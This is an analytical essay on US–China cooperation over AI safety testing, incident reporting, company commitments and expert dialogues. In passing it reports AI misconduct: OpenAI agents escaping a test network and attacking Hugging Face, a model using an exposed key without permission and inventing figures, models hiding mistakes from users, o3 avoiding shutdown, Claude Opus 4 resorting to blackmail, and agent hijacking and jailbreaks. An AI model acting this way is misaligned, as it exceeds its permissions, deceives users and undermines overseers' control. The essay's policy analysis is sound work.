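The best-known Chinese equivalent is *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a preprint that the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published in English in July 2025. The laboratory tested models from both countries, following a framework it had written with Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety. The tests covered seven risks: cyberattack, biological and chemical harm, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research by AI, deception and scheming, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems.

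The laboratory placed each model in a green, yellow or red zone for each risk. Green means that developers can deploy the model with routine monitoring, yellow means that it needs stronger controls, and red means that they should suspend development or deployment. No model was in the red zone for any risk. All were green for cyberattack and uncontrolled AI research. Most were green for self-replication and deception, although some reasoning models were yellow.

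Those results predate the agents that broke into Hugging Face by a year. A February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), added 17 harder cyber scenarios and a method that sets an attacking AI against a defending one to find and patch weaknesses. The same month, researchers from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and other bodies published their own frontier-risk tests in *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

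American engineers can read all this work, and the Shanghai report calls for collective action against the risks instead of presenting one country's models as a threat to the other. But a yellow rating means only that a model needs stronger controls. To fix the model, its developer needs to know which attack worked and how often. Because the Chinese bodies are research institutes, an American company also could not assume that their findings represented the Chinese government's view.

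Closed American models are harder for Chinese testers to evaluate. Anthropic bars users in China, and a Shanghai laboratory that sent Claude thousands of test questions through an intermediary could look like a company trying to distil the model. CAISI measured the full abilities of several closed American models with some safeguards switched off, which a Chinese institute could not do without the developer's help.

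### What public tests leave out

Public tests can reveal weaknesses that ordinary users would never notice. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a request mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. Programmers in both countries could use that finding, and neither government had to admit anything to make it available.

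But testers look for what might go wrong with a model, while incident reports describe what did go wrong, often because of the systems around the model. Hugging Face could not have learned from published weights that OpenAI had failed to isolate its test network, nor could Services Australia have learned from them that an agent had opened files on its Medicare portal. OpenAI's agents had also acted in ways that surprised OpenAI itself, so even a tester with the same models might not have thought to look for that behaviour. Near misses are even harder for outsiders to find because they leave no victim.

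Public testing is also lopsided, because the strongest American models are closed and many of the strongest Chinese ones are open. This was still true on 20 November 2026, when the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint report that the United States lacked an open-weight alternative that could compete with Chinese models on price and performance. American companies publish some weights, including those of gpt-oss, but a Chinese institute that tests gpt-oss will learn little about OpenAI's best closed model.

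Chinese officials could reasonably argue that because American testers can already examine GLM-5.2 in detail, Washington should tell Beijing more about failures in closed models in return. American officials could reply that US companies publish accounts of their accidents, which provide information that testing GLM-5.2 cannot. Both would have a point, since each government already gets, without trading for it, roughly the information the other would most like to withhold.

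Companies could also change the arrangement without a decision by either government. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, thinks the American strategy of focusing on frontier models may be losing ground to cheaper open models, which gives American companies a reason to open more of theirs. Chinese developers want to earn more from their models. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, for example, requires larger companies to sign a separate agreement before selling access to the model. If Moonshot stopped publishing weights, the US government would lose its easiest way to examine the company's models.

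### Safety findings as weapons in a race

Critics say that American evaluations of Chinese models serve competition. The 2025 release on DeepSeek is good evidence for this view. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick celebrated an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", said that American AI "dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and to study the state of international competition. The main findings also included cost, although a model's price has nothing to do with its safety. GPT-5 mini did similar work for 35% less than the best DeepSeek model, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

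The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". It points out that CAISI found a widening gap between the two countries' models, while an independent index showed a fairly steady one.

The measurements look less partisan than the press release. CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and that no public hijacking attack worked on GLM-5.2. An office that only wanted to discourage customers would have no reason to publish either result. CAISI's estimate of GLM-5.2's cyber skills also agrees with UK AISI's, which is less directly involved in the rivalry, though it is an ally of CAISI. Politics has had more scope to influence which country's models are tested and what goes in the headline.

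Some Americans openly want the results to support restrictions. The Just Security article, by a former State Department official, argues that testing would provide evidence for rules barring American firms from hosting certain Chinese models. It also urges the government to "go on offense" against China's AI developers. Chinese developers who read both proposals would find it hard to see the next CAISI report as well-intentioned advice.

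The Chinese journal Wenhua Zongheng translated a report on Chinese AI by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The report recommended that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major release. The journal's introduction, carried by the Chinese news site Huxiu in September 2026, said these supposed security threats were ultimately a way to lobby the American state to suppress China. It linked the alarm to a fear that cheap Chinese models would weaken America's control over the world's digital infrastructure.

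Treasury Secretary Bessent added to this suspicion on 20 November. He told CNBC that any AI-based attack seen today originated in Chinese models, which had spread around the world and were dangerous, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos*. Taken literally, this is false, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July and the criminals and spies in Anthropic's reports used Claude. The tests support a narrower warning, that capable Chinese models with weak safeguards are freely available and nobody can recall them. The same is true of any open-weight model with the same weaknesses, wherever it comes from.

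The exaggeration matters because Bessent leads the American side of the AI dialogue. The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* reports that he had said in September that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away on AI. Chinese officials would have to wonder whether he would soon reveal in an interview a flaw they had admitted to him.

### Telling the developer first

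Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software usually tell its maker privately, allow time for a repair (often 90 days) and then publish. This process has worked between a foreign tester and a Chinese AI company at least once. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek had left a database containing users' chat histories open to the internet. Wiz told DeepSeek, which closed the database before Wiz published.

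That flaw was in DeepSeek's servers, where the company could fix it for everyone at once. A flaw in published weights is harder to fix because users have to download a new version, and whether they do depends on whom the flaw harms. A company whose agents follow instructions in strangers' emails has good reason to install a safer model, but a criminal who uses a model to write exploits will keep the old one. Private notice would therefore help most with hijacking and least with weak refusals.

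The published tests do not clearly show whether any developer fixed a model because of them. GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other Chinese open-weight models, but it comes from a different company than the DeepSeek models that failed in 2025, and CAISI used different tests.

For misuse, the best time to warn a developer is before it releases the weights. Moonshot made Kimi K3 available on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The American and British institutes published their assessment on 23 July, including the finding that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks. That left four days, probably too few to retrain the model and test it again. TechInformed reports that Moonshot then released the weights. A private warning would have given Moonshot more useful time only if the company had also agreed to delay the release, and a Chinese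 company might not do that at the request of two foreign governments.

Officials in Washington would also object. A private warning gives a Chinese competitor free help with security, and the Commerce Department has put Z.ai, under its former name Zhipu, on a list of companies that Americans need a licence to supply with controlled technology. As with incident reports, an American laboratory might need a licence to send Z.ai details that it could freely publish.

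The main reason to tell the developer is that Americans use these models, so a repair would protect them too. The House committee found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, and the programming tools Cursor and Windsurf have built in models from Z.ai. Z.ai also seems to have staff who could act on a warning, since three of them worked with Concordia AI on Tse, Galeev and colleagues' *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

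Notice would need a deadline, or it could become an excuse for delay. The former official who wrote for Just Security recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the Commerce Department then held the results for months because its leaders could not decide what to do. In the meantime, DeepSeek could not fix flaws it had not been told about, and the model's users could not protect themselves. CAISI could instead send the developer the attack and its success rate immediately, publish a general warning to users the same day, and withhold the working details from the public for 30 days. It could leave the political questions for its public report.

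## Chinese companies' safety commitments and sharing between developers

Usually only the developer of an AI model can fix it, so American and Chinese companies could in principle warn each other directly while their governments work out what a notice should contain. Chinese developers have signed two sets of safety commitments that such warnings could build on, but neither requires a company to tell a foreign competitor when something goes wrong.

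### The commitments of December 2024

In December 2024, 17 companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). They included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai). Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi, was not among them. The commitments are voluntary but carry some official weight. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) explains that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology guides the alliance. The ministry also houses the think tank that announced the commitments, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). Earlier recommendations from the alliance became a basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

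Companies make six commitments: to put someone in charge of AI safety, have experts attack each model before release, protect their data, secure the systems that run their models, disclose the models' limitations, and research new risks.

The commitment on secure systems comes closest to a duty to report. Companies agree to "identify and report security vulnerabilities in the infrastructure", and to have emergency procedures, clear responsibilities and a plan for improvements after an incident. But the text does not specify who should receive the reports or how soon, so a company could meet the reporting requirement by reporting vulnerabilities only internally.

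The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024, are more demanding than the Chinese text. Signatories agree to set thresholds for severe risks, decide in advance what to do if a model crosses one, and publish the plan. The Chinese text calls only for "realistic" risk baselines, which a company could set at a level it already meets. Singer suggests that firm red lines may have seemed too restrictive to a government that wanted AI to boost the economy.

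Zhipu (now Z.ai) was the only Chinese company among the 16 that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, although the organisers had approached others. MiniMax and 01.AI signed later. In October 2025, Elmgren, Singer and Guest judged in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that compliance was patchy worldwide and that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments. Z.ai staff have since helped write a proposed risk framework for open-weight models, but it does not bind the company.

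### Additions in 2025 and 2026

The alliance's commitments have had more visible follow-up. By January 2026, 22 companies had signed them, according to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance. In July 2025, 18 companies published accounts of what they had done under the six headings. CAICT calls these accounts the results of responsible practice, so they are unlikely to describe failures frankly.

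The same month, CnAISDA, the Chinese network for AI safety institutes, launched an expanded version, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). It adds a promise to study and prevent misuse of AI in high-risk fields, and a seventh commitment, to take part in international dialogues and share experience of identifying, assessing and reducing risks. A Chinese company could keep the seventh commitment by talking to an American company about past incidents, but it could also do so by giving a conference talk.

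Elmgren and colleagues noted that DeepSeek was absent from this second round. A reader commented below their article that the new text was a plan for future work that companies had not yet signed, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was carrying out the first set of commitments. The published framework fits the reader's account, because it presents CnAISDA's members as the initiators and lists no companies. DeepSeek's absence is therefore weak evidence that it had lost interest.

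Chinese companies do not yet have a good system for warning each other. CAICT reported in January that information about vulnerabilities, past cases and defences was scattered among companies, with no shared platform, so most companies could not learn from others when they ran into trouble. The industry also lacked an agreed procedure for reporting, assessing and repairing flaws. An American developer that wanted to warn its Chinese counterparts would have to find the right person at each company.

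A newer French-led call for better incident reporting could in theory include both countries, since it remains open to new supporters. Seven companies joined governments in the call on 9 November 2026, and in it developers promised to give information about known risks. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) names four of the companies, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, none of which is Chinese. The French announcement gave no timetable or penalties.

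### What developers publish about failures

DeepSeek's most candid safety disclosure is probably its September 2025 paper in Nature on its R1 model. The company acknowledged that a jailbreak could make R1 produce dangerous content, such as plans for making explosives. It rated R1's safety as moderate without DeepSeek's separate filters, roughly level with an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and much better with them. The disclosure was useful to anyone running R1 without those filters, but DeepSeek published it eight months after releasing the weights.

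Z.ai's 2025 technical report on GLM-4.5 gives the model's scores on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions, and says the model needed to improve on unfairness and bias. Such questions test whether a model can recognise a safe answer, but not whether an agent will resist an attacker.

OpenAI discloses more about what its models did wrong. In September 2026 it published six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. In one, a model looking for earnings figures in a California county used an exposed access key without permission, failed to get the figures and made them up. In another, models in training added instructions to their own summaries to hide mistakes from the user. OpenAI said it would now publish such cases before it had fully fixed the behaviour.

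The table compares the main public disclosures of the three companies.

| | DeepSeek | Z.ai | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release test results | Safety tests of R1, published months after release | Ability scores for GLM-5.2; safety scores for GLM-4.5 | System cards, which report safety tests when a model comes out |
| Known failures | R1's weakness to jailbreaks | GLM-4.5's results on unfairness and bias | Six cases of misbehaviour, with some causes still unfixed |
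| Incident reports | A brief notice of attacks on its service in January 2025 | No widely known report | A 37-page report on the Hugging Face attack |
| Contact for reporting flaws | A general service address and public issue pages | Public issue pages beside its code | A bug bounty programme, which pays people who report security flaws |

The last row matters most in an emergency. When Wiz found DeepSeek's exposed database, its researchers wrote to every DeepSeek email address and LinkedIn profile they could find or guess. The database was closed within about half an hour, so the company could respond quickly once a message got through. A public issue page would have been a bad place to report the flaw, because anyone reading it could have copied the data before the database was closed.

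Chinese safety experts already learn from American disclosures. CAICT's discussion of models slipping out of control relies on named American examples, including OpenAI's o3, which avoided shutdown in 7 of 100 tests, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs of one experiment. CAICT also measured how often models make things up, and found rates above 10% for language models and above 30% for those that also handle images or sound. But it did not name the models it tested, so an American company could not use the results to decide which Chinese model to avoid.

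### The Frontier Model Forum

The leading American developers also share information privately through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its other members are Amazon and Meta, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page. In March 2025 all six signed an agreement to share three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes:

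- Vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data.
- Threats, including who is trying to break into or manipulate models and the traces they leave.
- Worrying capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or acting without human control.

Sharing is voluntary, and the information stays among the members. By February 2026 they had exchanged details of security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. They had also used the agreement to develop tests and guidance for requests that could serve either legitimate work or an attack. The update says this helped members make their models safer, but it doesn't give the number of exchanges or an example of a fix.

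The Forum treats incident reporting as a separate, more formal process. The agreement would therefore not require a member whose agents escaped from a test to warn the others, although the member could choose to.

No Chinese company belongs to the Forum. The published entry rules do not mention nationality, so a Chinese company could apply. It would have to show that it can build frontier models. It would also have to publicly acknowledge their risks, publish its guidelines for dealing with them, and prove that a safety review can delay or stop a release. Finally, it would have to support outside testing and help fund the Forum for at least three years. Z.ai could probably show that it can build frontier models, but its public documents do not clearly show that it meets the other requirements.

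Even a well-qualified Chinese applicant would face a larger obstacle, because members now use the Forum to help each other catch Chinese companies distilling their models, according to a Bloomberg report in Hindustan Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. Members would be very unlikely to let a company such as DeepSeek join meetings about detecting its own accounts.

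The Forum plans to try sharing information with other frontier companies, which could allow a narrower form of sharing with a Chinese developer. Members could send the developer reports of jailbreaks they had already fixed, while keeping information about threats and dangerous capabilities within the Forum. The plan does not mention Chinese companies, and members would need a good reason to include one.

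Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a new standards body, without government oversight, which they hope to launch by early 2027. It would write guidelines for reporting safety incidents, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. If it published them, Chinese developers could use the same categories without joining, which would make it easier to compare, for example, American and Chinese reports of agents escaping a test network.

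### Competition law, distillation and government pressure

Competition law already makes American companies cautious about sharing information with each other. People familiar with the Forum's work on distillation told Bloomberg that members were sharing only limited information because they did not know how much antitrust rules allowed. A warning about a planted instruction that hijacks agents should be fairly easy to defend against an antitrust challenge. The legal risk would be greater if OpenAI and DeepSeek agreed to delay their next models until both had fixed the problem, because a regulator could see the agreement as two competitors restricting supply.

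The distillation dispute has also cast suspicion on several of the most obvious Chinese partners. The September advisory from the NSA, FBI and CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) from American models, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Four of the six were among the first signatories of the alliance's safety commitments. An American lawyer would now struggle to approve a private technical exchange with any of them. Chen and Li report that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation to justify suppressing Chinese AI companies.

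Government pressure can also discourage exchanges that the law permits. In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a CnAISDA member, on its Entity List, which restricts trade and technology transfers. Elmgren and colleagues note that the list does not forbid non-commercial contact, but its limits are unclear for something as technical as AI, so researchers may avoid contact to be safe.

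Even exchanges with allies may be shrinking. Chen and Li cite a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test its latest model before release. British officials reportedly feared that American companies were following their government's protectionism. If those fears are right, the companies would be even less willing to give a Chinese developer early access.

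### Papers, shared tools and bug reports

Engineers can still help each other without a formal agreement. In August 2025, researchers at Tsinghua University reported that 46.6% of the Chinese vocabulary in OpenAI's GPT models was polluted, meaning it reflected undesirable text in the training data. According to CAICT, the researchers found that the problem continued in GPT-5. OpenAI could read the paper and change how it prepares Chinese text without meeting the researchers.

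Shared software gives companies an even stronger reason to report flaws. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol in 2024 as a standard way to connect models to outside data and tools, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent have since adopted it. A Chinese engineer who finds a weakness in the protocol can report it to the maintainers, and a fix would also protect American users. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory uses Inspect, the British institute's testing software, so improvements can benefit testers in both countries.

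Warnings can also spread through public notices. A Chinese national cybersecurity centre warned that Ollama, an American open-source program for running models, left a connection open without a password by default when people used it to run DeepSeek privately. An attacker could reach the model over the internet. The warning identified the exposed port (11434), so users in any country could act on it.

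### Whether companies can keep each other's secrets

Companies can probably exchange fixes more easily than governments can. A company can report a bug without making an official admission for its country. It may also depend on the other company's product working, for example because its customers use both. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues observe that companies in rival countries often cooperate for commercial reasons unrelated to politics (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025).

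A fix may also reveal very little. Bucknall and colleagues cite early locks against unauthorised nuclear detonation, whose basic designs the United States shared with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. These locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. A rule that stops an agent from obeying instructions in a stranger's email could similarly reveal little. But some safety methods also make models more capable, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, so an American company would have to check each fix before sending it.

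The main objection is that a Chinese company cannot guarantee that it will keep such information from its government. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support intelligence work. If Anthropic privately told Z.ai about a security flaw in its coding software, China's rules on software flaws would also require Z.ai to pass the report to the government, even if it had promised Anthropic confidentiality.

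Chinese officials reply that American companies work with US security agencies. They often cite PRISM, the programme revealed by Edward Snowden in 2013, through which the NSA collected users' data from American internet companies. More recent examples include OpenAI's appointment of Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, to its board in 2024 and the Pentagon's 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to $200 million each.

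The reply is fair about confidentiality, because an American company cannot promise a Chinese one that the US government will never see a message. American companies have more room to resist their government, however. In 2016, Apple publicly fought an FBI demand to help unlock an iPhone, and a Chinese company could hardly do the same with the Ministry of State Security. But US surveillance orders can be secret, so a Chinese engineer might never learn that American officials had read her report.

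Companies in both countries should assume that the other country's government may read whatever they send. An American developer could still send a Chinese developer a fix it has already installed itself, with a short description of the problem. If the flaw has not been fixed, the developer should tell only the software's maintainers, as with a notice between governments.

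## Scientists' dialogues between China and the West

Scientists who meet to discuss AI risk have less reason than companies to worry about what a rival government might learn, since they mostly discuss research they have published or will soon publish. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together mainly computer scientists, who sign a public statement at the end of each meeting. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University run a less public series of meetings for national security experts.

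### The five IDAIS meetings

Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua convened the first dialogue in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, and Zhang is a former president of Baidu. Nineteen people signed a statement, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), which appeared the day before the Bletchley summit opened.

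The Safe AI Forum, which organises the series, has since held four more meetings. The table shows what each one asked for.

| Meeting | Main demands | On incidents and emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Registration of powerful models, outside audits, a third of AI research money for safety | Governments should "track AI incidents" |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Five "red lines" that no AI system should be able to cross | No passage on reporting incidents |
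| Venice, September 2024 | Proof of safety before release, research on verification | "a global contingency plan to respond to severe AI incidents" |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Protection against AI systems that deceive people or escape control | Developers should monitor models before and after release |
| London, April 2026 | Protection against cyberattacks and biological misuse by non-state actors | Governments should "share AI-enabled cyber threat indicators" |

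Under the Beijing red lines, set out in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead its designers or regulators about any of these. Because the red lines concern what a system is able to do, a developer would cross one by building a model capable of such a cyberattack, even if the model never attacked anyone. Tests could reveal this capability before it caused damage, but an incident report would usually come afterward.

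IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the Venice statement, is the most useful one for an incident channel. In it, the scientists ask each state first to develop authorities that can detect and respond to AI incidents at home. Those authorities would then write a contingency plan together. They would also commit to registering models, reporting incidents and setting "tripwires", and an international body would bring them together. Starting at home is sensible because there are gaps in what each government learns from its own developers.

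The same statement comes close to proposing a duty to warn. It suggests that states could give AI engineers "an individual duty to protect the public interest", like that of doctors or lawyers. An engineer with this duty who saw the record of the Medicare breach in August 2026 might have pressed OpenAI to tell Australia that week instead of in September. But the statement does not specify whom an engineer should warn, or whether "the public" includes people in other countries.

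By the time of the Shanghai meeting, the scientists thought some existing systems could undermine their creators' controls and were inclined to do so. The signatories included Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

The London statement is narrower and more urgent. It predicts that within a year, non-state actors with very few resources will have some hacking abilities that only states used to have. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the text in both languages. The statement says the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate, and calls arrangements between the leading AI countries to share threat information "essential". It also asks governments and developers to agree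 on a level of hacking ability that would trigger tests and a delayed release. The scientists thought delays were especially important for open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw them once they are released.

The statement mentions loss of control only briefly, as a more distant risk. A government that prepared only for the criminals and terrorists the statement describes would not have been ready for the July attack on Hugging Face, which no human ordered.

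### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) began their AI dialogue in October 2019. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024) reports that the two teams met regularly in neutral countries, with funding from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, and continued through the pandemic. By June 2026 they had held 14 rounds, or about two a year, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Over the same period, the two governments held one day of AI talks, in Geneva.

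The participants are close to government but not part of it. Colin Kahl, who had been the Pentagon's under secretary for policy under President Biden, was leading the American delegation when he spoke at an event recorded by Brookings (2025).

Neither team could be sure what the other meant by its terms, so each wrote its own glossary. China Daily reports that Kahl described the result, published in August 2024, as a shared glossary, but Brookings describes it as two parallel ones, one American and one Chinese. Parallel glossaries are probably more useful, because a single agreed definition can hide a disagreement that two definitions would expose. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow, told China Daily that the point was "understanding why we define things differently".

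The incident channel needs this kind of work. The American guidance on control incidents excludes cases in which an attacker steers the agent, whereas China's rules on cyber incidents cover damage from almost any cause. If each team wrote down what it meant by "AI incident", officials could see that a hijacked agent counts in China but not in the United States. They could then decide whether to report such cases, without either government having to change its rules.

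The dialogue has also produced *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, written by Melanie Sisson and other members of both delegations. In July 2025, CISS co-hosted a workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI with Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment and groups from Oxford and Tsinghua. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), the participants came from five parts of the world and included people from industry and international organisations. They met under the Chatham House rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The workshop took place 14 months before the two presidents agreed to set up a channel.

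### From a meeting to an official text

Brookings makes the strongest claim for the dialogue's influence. Its *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* lists "agreements to emphasize the importance of maintaining human control over nuclear decisionmaking" among the dialogue's contributions. Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle in Lima in November 2024.

The experts may well have helped, since they could test the wording before either government was ready to discuss it. But Brookings does not make clear whether the agreements it refers to were among the experts or between the presidents, and neither official text from Lima credits the dialogue. The State Department had also been pressing China directly for this commitment. The public record therefore shows that the experts and the presidents reached the same position, but not that the experts' work led to the presidents'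 agreement.

The dialogues are most clearly connected to CnAISDA, China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, through the people involved in both. The Venice statement praised the new institutes and urged governments to fund them properly, and CnAISDA appeared five months later. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a Carnegie study by Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), attributes it to leading Chinese experts. One of its members is the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, whose director, Wang Zhongyuan, had signed the Beijing and Venice statements. In July 2025, according to Concordia AI, an official of China's planning commission publicly confirmed that several institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government". However, Britain and the United States already had such institutes, so China had a reason to create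 its own regardless of the Venice statement.

There is less evidence that the dialogues influenced Chinese policy on emergency preparedness. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China's main AI conference released in July 2025, calls for emergency response and a global framework for sharing information about threats. A year later, the conference's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) called for "risk warning and emergency response systems". Both documents resemble the Venice statement, but officials could have borrowed from China's Cybersecurity Law, which has had a chapter on monitoring, early warning and emergency response since 2017.

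The scientists had access to Chinese officials. IDAIS reports that they presented their statements to senior officials after the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, and that the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm". That is the organisers' own account, and expressing enthusiasm did not commit the officials to anything. Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award and Nobel Prize winner, also met Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai and a Politburo member, in July 2025. Concordia AI thinks it likely that Hinton raised loss of control in his meetings with officials, but the official summaries do not specify which risks they discussed.

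The organisers' accounts do not describe a similar presentation in Washington. If there was none, Chinese officials have had more direct exposure to the scientists' case for reporting incidents than the American officials who would have to answer China's messages.

### How often researchers work together

A dialogue lasts a few days, but people writing a paper together may work closely for months. Bucknall and colleagues define "coordination" as acknowledging shared views or pursuing common goals separately, and "collaboration" as working jointly towards a goal. By these definitions, signing an IDAIS statement is coordination and writing a paper together is collaboration.

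American and Chinese researchers work together more than their countries' politics would suggest, and more than researchers from any other pair of countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers, and it stayed first in the years that followed.

But researchers in the United States write most of their safety papers without a foreign co-author, so even their most frequent foreign partner contributes to only a minority of them. Bucknall and colleagues also leave out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete. Their figures therefore end before the Geneva talks, the distillation dispute and Beijing's reported travel advice to leading researchers, and contact may have shrunk since then.

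The figures also classify organisations by country, so a paper by Microsoft staff in Beijing and Seattle could count as a US–China collaboration even though all its authors work for one company. Papers like that do little to help a Chinese developer find the right person at OpenAI in an emergency.

### What scientists can tell each other

Suppose an OpenAI researcher had attended a dialogue in Shanghai on 6 July 2026, the day after her colleagues found test agents with administrator rights over one of the company's servers. She could have discussed published experiments in which models evaded monitoring, explained what American engineers mean by "loss of control", and said that she was becoming more worried about agents that cooperate. A Chinese researcher who heard her could then have checked his own test network.

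A Western researcher could hardly tell a Chinese counterpart about an unfixed flaw in a server. Her employment contract would probably forbid it, she might need an export licence, and others could exploit the flaw. A Chinese researcher who knew of a similar failure would face China's rules on work secrets. The two would therefore not discuss the incidents each most needed to hear about.

Guest and Williams warn in *Topics for track IIs* that such talks can spread knowledge of how to build dangerous systems, or unintentionally disclose how capable a country's systems are. Even a vague remark can reveal too much. If the OpenAI researcher had said "we have seen this in our newest model", she would have told the other participants what an unreleased model could do. Participants can reduce this risk by discussing only published work, but they could learn much of that by reading.

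A former official has similar limits. Kahl may know how the Pentagon would react to a faulty Chinese drone, but he cannot disclose classified facts or promise what the present government will do. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former official who takes part in the dialogue, says that governments keep "total deniability" over what the experts conclude. This helps people try out ideas, but it would be no use in a notification, because a port manager who hears that an AI agent may be in her booking system needs to know that somebody in Washington vouches for the message.

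Experts can still prepare material for officials to use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association have issued a joint statement on biosecurity and AI. A joint group of this kind could draft the common list of pathogens that the two governments would need for warnings about biological misuse. The governments would have to choose the final list and decide whether its use is obligatory.

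### Who attends, and how freely they speak

Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* reports that Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who attended the IDAIS meeting in Beijing, found "remarkable agreement" there. This is not surprising, because the convenors invite people who already take extreme risks seriously, and researchers who think these risks are exaggerated might have disagreed.

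There is some evidence that the agreement extends beyond the participants in these dialogues. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 policy and company documents from the two countries, excluding international declarations, and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. However, the documents date mostly from 2021 to early 2024 and include an executive order that President Trump has since revoked.

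China-US Focus makes nearly the opposite complaint about expert talks on AI, that most participants come from foreign policy and the military, and too few from science or industry. This criticism applies more to the Brookings series than to IDAIS, whose Beijing statement carries the names of Zhipu's chief executive and ByteDance's head of research. But company leaders and research heads are seldom the on-call staff who respond to incidents.

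Edelman's answer to sceptics is that outside experts may have better ideas than officials, because officials rarely have time for 100 hours of discussion on one subject. He does not claim that the experts have better access. This is a good defence of the talks as preparation, but it does not show that the participants represent anyone.

Chinese experts are only partly free to speak about AI risks. Many work for universities or institutes that depend on the state, and publicly describing an accident at a favoured Chinese company could damage their careers. They have more freedom to discuss the dangers of AI in general. In July 2025, for example, Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI three months earlier, said publicly that self-improving systems could exceed humans' ability to predict and control them.

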